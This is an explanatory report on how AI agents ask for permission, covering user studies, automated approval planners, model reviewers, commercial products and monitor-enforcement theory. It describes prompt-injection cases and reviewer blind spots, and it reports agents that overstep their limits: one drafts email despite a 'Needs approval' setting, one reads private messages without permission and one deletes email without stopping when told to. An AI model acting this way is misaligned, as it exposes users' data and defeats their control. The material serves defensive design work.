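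Agents can ask for permission far more often than phone apps do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often prompts prevented one.

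Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a prompt affects decisions. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

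| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

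More information clearly helped participants, but they took longer. The further improvement from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half the requests participants saw were unsafe, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users, so approval rates in real use could be higher.

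Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry on a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only on those that a model reviewer referred to them. The third group set rules in advance, marking spending, sending, deleting and access to private data as "allow", "ask" or "never".

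| | Asked about everything | Model reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that was asked about everything approved 40%. In the group with a model reviewer, the reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved the ones that went ahead. Comparisons with the own-rules group are less certain because some of its participants joined later, without random assignment.

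Some of these approvals were reasonable. Of the people asked about everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a user may well want even if she didn't think of it. The 35% who let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet are harder to explain.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure fatigue, because participants made only 12 or 18 decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who reads five requests carefully and another who has stopped reading by the three-hundredth. Participants in the experiments approved too much even without a long series of prompts, and in Yan's study the group with the most prompts also blocked the most. The evidence that frequent prompts make people careless still comes mainly from older research and from users who switched the prompts off.

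### Comparing ways to involve the user

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing permission designs without recruiting people for each one. Its Janus-Core agent can run with many different permission designs, and Janus-Harness tests them automatically. The paper identifies the main choices in how to involve a user and introduces six "permission assistants" that make these choices differently. It evaluates the assistants on privacy, security and the burden on the user, in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

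They found that input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help with decisions could reduce the user's mental effort. Designs also had to allow for fatigue, and no assistant was best in every situation. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell which. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule suited to one case could be wrong for a later one.

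Tests with simulated users can show that a design stops working if people get tired, but not how soon real people get tired. The finding that no design is always best depends less on how realistic the simulated users are, because a few situations in which different designs work best are enough to establish it.

### Predicting the user's answer

If a user's decisions are consistent, software could learn them and ask her less often. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether an imagined assistant could share certain data with a tool. They could answer always, never, or just for this time, in which case the assistant would ask again. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

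The researchers then combined two prediction methods. A language model received the person's earlier answers and details such as their age and how much they valued privacy. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, added predictions based on people who had given similar answers. Together, the two methods matched 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier answers and 77.7% with answers about one to four requests. But participants had allowed 69.3% of these requests, so always sharing would have been more accurate than the model with no history.

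An unnecessary refusal can delay a task or make it fail, but the user can correct it, whereas she can't take back an unwanted disclosure. The combined model shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person would have refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where they would have agreed. In 100 requests with the same mix of cases, that comes to about five unwanted disclosures and ten unnecessary refusals. At that rate, an agent that made 20 such decisions a day would make about one unwanted disclosure daily.

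Acting only on confident predictions is safer. The most confident quarter were 94.4% accurate, but the user would still have to answer the other three-quarters of the requests. The model did worst on some of the most sensitive data, such as payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time. It withheld them in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them, so an agent that relied on it would still have to ask about most purchases.

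These figures count only "always" and "never" answers, about 45% of the total, and exclude requests that people wanted to decide case by case, which are probably harder to predict. The model also learns people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time, and Wu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches such a decision.

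*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tests the same idea on permissions for phone apps. Its personalised model agreed with users 70.42% of the time, and the paper likewise recommends leaving uncertain decisions to the user.

### Planning to need fewer approvals

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, reduces the number of prompts by planning tasks differently. They measure autonomy in two ways. The approval load is the total number of approvals needed for the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that it completes with no more than k approvals each:

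```
load   =  Σ v(i)   over all completed tasks i
TCR@k  =  (number of completed tasks with v(i) ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)
```

Here v(i) is the number of tool calls in task i that fail the policy check and so need approval. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do on its own. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared protected agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents that had no limit on approvals, which made the protection seem to hurt performance more than it did.

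PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can try to avoid calls that would fail a check. Before it reads hidden text, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, so that she makes one decision about a ten-item to-do list instead of ten decisions. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent endorsement for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

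On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action had an approval load of 48.2. Adding label checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With o4-mini, the load was 19.2 for PRUDENTIA and 36.8 for FIDES. An agent can lower its load by failing more tasks, since only completed tasks count. But PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, a difference too small to explain PRUDENTIA's lower load.

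The researchers also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which browser agents work on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the model and site, ordinary agents needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task, and injected text diverted them in 15% to 61% of cases. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. The tasks suited it because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading any hidden text.

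The results assume that users approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Hossain and colleagues' participants did much worse than that. A mistake also does more harm when the user is giving an endorsement, because an endorsement covers several actions at once.

### How many prompts a day?

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of rule matters. Assume an agent does 25 tasks a day, each with four tool calls that only read and two that change or send something. That makes 150 calls a day, 50 of which change or send something. Suppose 30% of those 50 are irreversible, and untrusted text influences the agent's actions in 10% of tasks, about the rate Costa and colleagues found for travel tasks. Suppose also that a quick decision takes the user 8 seconds, the average for people in Yan's study who were asked about everything, and a careful one takes 33 seconds, the median for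 the most effective screen in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| When the agent asks | Prompts per day | Quick decisions | Careful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 25 × 6 = 150 | 20 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Before irreversible acts | 50 × 30% = 15 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Before acts that untrusted data influenced | 50 × 10% = 5 | 40 seconds | 3 minutes |

Few people would spend 83 minutes a day on approvals, so in practice users who are asked about everything will decide quickly or not read the prompts. The other two rules leave users time to decide carefully, but which one asks less often depends on the work. Untrusted text influenced the plan in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, and at that rate the last rule would produce 22 prompts. Letting the user endorse the text once per task, as in PRUDENTIA, would reduce that to 11.

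The rules also protect against different problems. Asking only about untrusted influence wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the wrong person because it misunderstood its user. Asking only about irreversible acts would let an attacker change calendar entries, which the user could restore only if she noticed. Asking in either situation would mean about 18 or 19 prompts a day, if the two situations occur independently.

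Asking before irreversible actions roughly matches what users care about. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners considered both whether they could undo an action and whether it matched what they wanted. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends also considering how much damage an action could do. A system that followed this advice would block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and ask about the rest. If Muse had been required to ask before irreversible actions, it would have had to check with Robb before giving out his address.

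### How much should security depend on the user?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that agents still need people to take part in security decisions. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the products ask for approval while the agent is working, but none uses trust labels, one of the methods academics study most. The wide use of prompts reflects what companies find practical, since a prompt is much easier to add than labels for all of a user's data. It isn't evidence that prompts work, and the paper finds that users face either approval fatigue or agents they can't control.

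The case for relying on the user as little as possible is that users may tire of checking an agent's actions, while code applies the same check the three-hundredth time as it did the first. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes treating a user's request as permission for the specific operations it implies. If a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, that transfer needs no further approval, but the request doesn't authorise any other transfer.

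Hossain and colleagues' work supports enforcing a restriction in code when the user has stated it clearly. They built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. In their test of approval screens, people who saw the same kind of evidence still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough. Still, if a user has said "summary totals only", there is little reason to ask her whether to send the raw data.

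However, code can't enforce a restriction nobody has stated or tell whether the person asking about a family reunion is really a cousin. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that label checks can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks, because the model may still misunderstand what the user wants. A useful prompt therefore asks about something the user knows, such as whether Daniel is the buyer she chose. A request to approve "send message" gives her little information and leaves her to work out whether someone has deceived the agent.

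It would be better still to learn in advance what the user wants, but Yan's participants mostly preferred to decide each case as it came up, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Protecting such users better would require some limits that they can't lift with a single tap, such as a cap on payments to new recipients. These limits would sometimes block payments that the user wants to make.

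## What do the personal agents on sale in 2026 enforce?

At least one product already has a limit that users can't lift with a tap. According to OpenAI's help pages, its Dots don't transfer money, so users have to take over the browser and make transfers themselves. Most other controls in current products depend on the user's answer to a prompt or on a model reviewer, and users can't always tell which of the two allowed an action.

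### Dots: a separate computer and hidden passwords

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 (*Introducing dots*). Each Dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The separate computer helps keep a deceived Dot away from the files on the user's laptop, but it doesn't protect connected accounts, which may hold most of the user's mail and contacts.

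Since 2 December, Dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, describes how this works with the password manager 1Password:

1. The Dot asks to sign in to a website.
2. The user picks the saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves.
3. The browser signs in without showing the password to the model.
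4. The Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies.

As with IronCurtain's keys, injected text can't make the model reveal a password it has never received. But once the browser is signed in, an attacker who has misled the Dot doesn't need the password. The approval in step 2 covers a whole session, so a user who approves a login to check one order also gives the Dot access to the rest of that account. The protection doesn't cover a password the user pastes into the chat or a document.

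A separate setting controls which websites the Dot may open, but not what it does on them. "Always ask" requires approval for each new site, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow". OpenAI says it designed Dots to ask before making payments or bookings. This could mean either that ordinary code recognises a checkout or that a model has learned to stop at one. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

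Users can also set Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts. How reliably a Custom Rule holds depends on whether code or a model applies it.

The user can disconnect 1Password, sign the Dot out of a site, pause it or delete it. An activity list shows each step of the Dot's work. The user has less control over the memories it shares with ChatGPT, because she can't view, change or delete individual ones. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't erase what the Dot already has. If she ends the Dot's access to her mailbox, she still can't remove a particular fact it learned there. Xcelcor also notes that OpenAI hasn't published a list of the websites where Dots can sign in.

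OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, require approval by default for actions that change or send something. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that the agent's author can change this default. For some apps, the author can choose "Never ask" or set different rules for particular actions. So the person who runs the agent may not be the one who decided when it asks for approval. Some of these agents use one shared account so that employees don't have to log in themselves. This could recreate the confused deputy problem, because an employee could use the agent to reach data that her own account can't. OpenAI recommends giving the shared account only the access the agent needs, and not using anyone's personal account for it.

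### Muse: one virtual machine per user

Meta published its own account of Muse's design, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), on the day of the launch. In it, Sheasha hopes to show users "how — and how much" they can trust Muse. The main form of isolation is a dedicated virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer. The virtual machine holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026).

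A virtual machine of this kind mainly protects other people from a user's agent. If someone deceives one user's Muse, the virtual machine should keep the agent away from other users' data and Meta's own systems. It protects the user much less, because her data is inside the virtual machine with the agent. CaMeL and GAAP put a boundary between the model and the user's data, which is harder to build and interferes more with the agent's work.

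Shortly before launch, Meta rushed to fix a flaw in Muse's outer boundary that could have let a user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Isolation is deterministic, but it can still contain mistakes. Unlike a model's errors, these are in code that engineers can usually find and correct.

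Isolation also doesn't protect data that the agent can reach but the user never meant to share. Muse reportedly opened a technology columnist's Messages app and read his messages without explicit permission, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. Muse lacked a limit on which apps a task could access. The foundation adds that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default.

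In October 2025, Meta had proposed a general design rule for such cases in its *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that could come from an attacker.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a deterministic way to reduce the severity of security risks. It works well for narrow agents. For example, an agent that summarises web pages doesn't need the user's address, and one that sorts private files doesn't need to contact anyone.

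A general personal agent has all three properties most of the time. In the keyboard sale, Muse read a stranger's messages, had Robb's address and could send replies. The rule would have required supervision, but "always allow" let Muse proceed without Robb's approval. Protection then depends on any automatic check that remains. Muse has a reviewer called Sentinel, but if a reviewer accepts an earlier "always allow" as the user's decision, it has no basis for blocking a message that the permission covers.

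### Chrome: limits on websites and a reviewer that can't read them

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for an agent in the Chrome browser, which combines several methods that researchers have proposed. One model reads web pages and plans the next action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered content of the page, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The critic can veto an action and explain why, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

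For each task, Chrome also keeps one set of websites the agent may only read and another it may both read and act on. A separate component decides which sites are relevant, again without access to web content. If an advertisement on a page comes from a site outside both sets, the model doesn't receive it. The agent can send data it has read only to sites where it may act.

In the restaurant booking, these sets would stop the agent from pasting the user's appointments into an attacker's website, but not from sending them in a calendar invitation, because the agent has to be able to change the calendar to add the booking. The critic might still detect that attack, because the user never asked to invite anyone.

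Chrome asks the user before its agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank or medical service. It identifies these sites with a deterministic check of the address against a list. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model has no direct access to. Before a purchase or a message, the agent is supposed to ask the user or let them complete the step, but this depends on recognising that a click will buy or send something.

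### Claude's permission modes

Anthropic's Claude chatbot lets users set each connected tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asks for access to folders on the user's computer.

The coding agent Claude Code has several permission modes. In the default mode, it asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Another mode accepts edits automatically, and a planning mode lets the agent read and propose changes without making them. In auto mode, a reviewer model decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, this reviewer doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so text in a web page or file can't reach it directly. The text can still mislead the agent into proposing an action that looks like part of the user's request. The bypassPermissions mode skips approval by both the user and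 the reviewer.

Users of Claude Code can also write rules that allow or deny particular tools. Ordinary code applies these rules, and deny rules take priority. Enforcement is therefore deterministic, as in AgentSpec and Progent, but the rules' conditions are simpler.

### Tests of five agents

Michael and Roesner compared the 21 proposals they surveyed with five commercial agents, which they tested in late May and early June 2026. The agents were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Michael and Roesner used the walkthrough method, going through each app as an ordinary user would. They set permissions, gave the agents tasks and compared the results with the settings. For Claude, they could also read logged tool calls in the browser.

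All five products are closed-source, so the tests couldn't show what rules the agents use internally. A model may also behave differently when a test is repeated, so the tests can establish that a control failed at least once, but not how often it fails.

The clearest failure was that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The log confirms that Claude did not ask, and shows that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request, though that explanation may not be accurate. A draft does little harm by itself, but the setting's name implies that the user decides, and here a model apparently decided for her. She could prevent this only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

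Once a user had allowed Claude Cowork to read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions still had it if she reopened them from the history. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission to access Gmail. When OpenAI introduced agent mode, it promised that ChatGPT would ask before "actions of consequence" and that users could interrupt it or take over. That promise is consistent with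 the test result if the system decides which actions are consequential, but then a user who considers reading her mail consequential has no setting that makes the agent ask.

In another test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that imitated a prompt injection. It refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. A mistaken refusal is safer than an unwanted approval, but the user again had no control over the decision.

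Codex made its model reviewer more visible to users, with a separate setting that was off by default. The setting applied to every tool in a session, so users couldn't have the model review file changes while they approved or rejected emails themselves.

Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can neither inspect nor adjust. Commercial agents did better than the research proposals in that most let users change permissions later. They cite an earlier survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, which found that some ways to revoke access were missing or deceptive. The survey also found that the permission that takes effect could be broader than what users approve on screen, which is close to what Robb described.

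Some of this has changed since the tests. Unlike agent mode, dots now have a setting for which websites their remote browser may open. On 5 November, Anthropic added controls for companies that use Claude, including remote sign-out and lists of approved network addresses, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026). But signing someone out is different from withdrawing one folder permission, and individual subscribers have no administrator to use these controls.

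### OpenClaw: the owner sets the limits

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. Its owner can read the code and decide where the data is stored, so she doesn't have to trust a company's servers to the same extent. But she also has to isolate the agent herself. According to OpenClaw's documentation in early 2026, tools ran directly on the owner's computer unless she turned on sandboxing. A deceived agent could therefore do much of what its owner could do on that machine.

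Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, considers OpenClaw very useful but a major security challenge for companies. Security teams normally give privileged access, meaning accounts with unusually broad powers, to few people and watch it closely. An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work computer may create similar access without telling the security team.

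In early 2026, the security companies Censys and SecurityScorecard scanned the internet and found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach. An installation may still require a password or token, so outsiders couldn't necessarily get in, but an agent's control panel should rarely be visible to strangers. This is a network security problem, so a firewall or a private network connection would have helped, but a better language model wouldn't.

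OpenClaw was also the agent that deleted a safety researcher's email in the incident that Yan recounts. It had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. By her account, the agent's software shortened the conversation to make room and dropped her instruction to confirm before acting. She used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

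Shortening the conversation would not have removed a rule stored outside it, and an enforcement point could have held each deletion until she approved it. She also needed a stop button that didn't depend on the model, since she could stop the agent only by ending the program at the computer. The "Pause" command for Dots is in a menu outside the conversation, which is the right place if the command halts tool calls already under way.

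OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally with several layers of protection:

- Trusted control services manage the agents from outside.
- The Codex sandbox restricts what their programs can reach.
- Auto-review, a model reviewer, judges proposed actions.
- The agents have identities of their own.
- Monitoring lets staff observe what the agents do.

Only the reviewer relies on a model to judge each action. The other controls resemble those a company would use to manage any powerful program, and they address weaknesses that the two OpenClaw incidents exposed. An individual could set up a sandbox and separate accounts for her agent, but few people have the time or knowledge to run control services and watch the logs.

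### The controls compared

The table includes Codex because its reviewer is the best documented. A dash marks a point on which the sources give no clear answer.

| Product | Isolation | Credentials | User rules | Who judges an action | What the user can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Own computer, run by OpenAI | Model doesn't see 1Password logins | Website access, Custom Rules | A separate check; the user for logins, payments and bookings | Logins and apps, but not single memories |
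| Muse | Own virtual machine, run by Meta | — | Permissions such as "always allow" | Sentinel; the user | — |
| Claude chatbot | — | Connections through OAuth | Three settings per tool | The user, sometimes a model | Access to a tool |
| Claude Cowork | Folders the user allows | — | Folder permissions | The user, sometimes a model | Not folder access, when tested |
| Claude Code | Optional sandbox | — | Modes, allow and deny rules | Code, then the user or a model | Modes and rules |
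| Codex | Sandbox without network access by default | — | Rules for commands | Code, then the user or a model | Rules and the reviewer |
| Chrome | Two sets of websites per task | Model doesn't see saved passwords | — | A model critic; code for sensitive sites; the user | The user can stop a task |
| OpenClaw | Optional sandbox | On the owner's computer | Whatever the owner configures | Depends on the configuration | Everything, since the owner runs it |

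Companies mostly use deterministic controls for isolation and password handling. These controls require little knowledge of what the user wants, because hardly anyone wants a model to see their bank password. Judging an individual action requires much more of that knowledge, and companies rely on prompts and model reviewers to do it.

### The case for model reviewers

OpenAI makes the fullest case for automatic review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that constant approval prompts make people less safe. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. In the default mode, the user must approve anything outside those limits, even a routine network request. Some users respond by switching to full access, which removes the limits, and others approve commands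 they don't understand.

A third group writes rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything because Python is a general programming language. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Code enforced these rules deterministically, but the rules were so broad that enforcing them gave little protection.

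Auto-review uses a second model, instead of the user, to decide whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. The model considers the user's request, the context, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It can approve a risky step that the user explicitly requested and refuse the same step if the idea came from a web page. A fixed rule would treat both cases the same unless it had labels like those in FIDES. Trębacz and colleagues also see an advantage in separating the roles, because the main agent has to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

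In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. If the reviewer refuses repeatedly, the system ends the run so that the agent can't keep rewording a request until one version passes.

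The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved, so it rarely gets in the way. OpenAI used other tests, including artificial cases, to measure safety, because users approve many things they shouldn't. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of injected actions that would have run an attacker's code, exposed secrets or uploaded data. The refusal rate fell to 90.2% when deletion and tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor.

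A check that misses about one overeager action in ten may still be better than relying on people. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the most helpful screen. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that critics can't assume a human decision is safer.

### The critics' reply

OpenAI doesn't treat Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to become deterministic. They add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

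That blind spot is larger for a personal agent. When a coding agent works in a sandbox, many mistakes affect only project files that the user can restore. A personal agent's work is largely sending, booking and buying, which all affect the outside world. In the earlier calculation of daily prompts, a third of its tool calls changed or sent something, compared with the 7% of Codex's actions that left the sandbox. A reviewer would have to judge a far larger share of the agent's actions, so the reviewer's errors would affect a larger share too. OpenAI's results come from programmers at one company, so they don't show how well the reviewer would judge a message to a Marketplace buyer.

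Michael and Roesner's objection is mainly about control. They want any permission system to disclose when a model makes a decision. A user who believes that "Needs approval" means her own approval has no reason to check whether a model is reviewing her agent's emails instead. If she knew, she could choose to review them herself. They also object to products that offer an automatic reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts.

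The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because code can enforce what the user has ruled out and leave the remaining cases to a model. Claude Code already works this way in auto mode, where a rule against a tool applies regardless of the reviewing model's verdict. But someone has to write that rule, and programmers are used to editing configuration files. The Claude chatbot serves a much wider public, and in Michael and Roesner's tests it had no setting that kept a tool available and guaranteed that the user would be asked before each use.

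## Which principles resist enforcement, and why?

Anthropic could add a setting that guarantees its chatbot asks before each use of a tool. Other gaps would remain however well companies built their products. An enforcement point, which theorists call a monitor, can't enforce some policies because it can act only on what has happened so far. Other policies depend on facts a monitor can't observe, or on principles that nobody can state as a clear rule. Loyalty is also hard to enforce because the company that runs the monitor may profit when the agent is disloyal.

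### Stopping the agent

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. Call the sequence of steps a run, σ, and its first i steps σ[..i]. P̂(σ) means that the run complies with the policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy P on a set of runs Π only if three conditions hold:

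```
1.  P(Π) is true exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every run σ in Π
2.  If P̂(τ) is false for a finite run τ, P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ
3.  If P̂(σ) is false, P̂(σ[..i]) is false for some i
```

The first condition means that each run complies or fails regardless of other runs. The second means that nothing the program does later can repair a violation. The third means that every violation shows up within a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

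"Never pay over $150" is a safety property. If an agent searches a shop, pays $90 and then tries to pay $160, the monitor refuses the third step because it would break the rule, and even a refund wouldn't undo the violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents that use tools and finds that code can also enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient, and a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

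Without a deadline, "Finish the task in good time" fails the second condition, because an unfinished run breaks the policy but could comply one step later. If the user sets a deadline of 6 p.m. on Friday, the policy becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be repaired. A monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the agent.

Schneider noted this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made it precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a waiting period after a failed login because it can refuse the next attempt, but it can't guarantee that every request gets an answer within a fixed time.

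A monitor of this kind can block actions but can't make anyone act. In one of Schneider's examples, it can prevent a seller who has received payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may do nothing. A personal agent's monitor could warn the user on Friday afternoon that the task is unfinished, which would help, but she would still have to finish it herself.

Designers can sometimes turn an obligation into a prohibition. For example, they can replace "log every action eventually," which isn't a safety property, with the safety property "take no action before logging it."

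The three conditions let a monitor use everything the agent has done so far, and some violations appear only when actions are considered together. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but together they could exceed what the user had agreed to share. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task. A guard that tracked the total disclosed prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless runs. *VIGIL* (2026) describes an agent monitor that also checks rules against the whole run so far.

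### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more if it can hold actions back and release them later, or add actions of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), call this kind of monitor an edit automaton. It reports to the program that its actions have gone through, but carries them out only once they form a compliant sequence. As long as code can check each finite run and doing nothing complies, an edit automaton can enforce any renewal property. For an infinite run σ, such a property satisfies:

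```
P̂(σ) is true  ⇔  P̂(σ′) is true for infinitely many beginnings σ′ of σ
```

A compliant run may break the policy for a while, provided it keeps returning to compliance. Suppose a user tells her agent to book a flight and a hotel together or not at all. The agent breaks this policy when it books the flight and complies again once it books the hotel. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to refuse the flight. An edit automaton can hold the flight booking until the agent also books the hotel, then send both.

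This works only if the action can wait. The fare may rise in the meantime, or the agent may need the airline's confirmation before it can choose a hotel. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ray makes a similar point with the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment, but a monitor that has to allow or block each payment immediately can't. Editing therefore helps with files and drafts, but much less with messages and purchases, where the agent needs an answer from someone outside.

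### Comparing one run with another

Some policies fail the first condition because they concern how runs relate to each other. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named the larger class that includes these policies. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, with each set containing every run that one acceptable system could produce. For example, nobody can tell from one run whether a service's average response time over all runs is under a second.

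Information flow resists enforcement because a single output may not show whether a system leaks a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily each time, so it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second system leaks the secret bit by always outputting it, but each of its outputs could also have come from the first system.

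Pandey and colleagues give an example with a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why she is busy. She is free at 10 and at 11. If her other appointment is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers 10, and if it is a confidential job interview, it offers 11. Both offers are true and look harmless. The leak is visible only when someone compares the two runs, t and t′:

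```
If  task(t) = task(t′)  and  D(t) = D(t′),  then  output(t) = output(t′)
```

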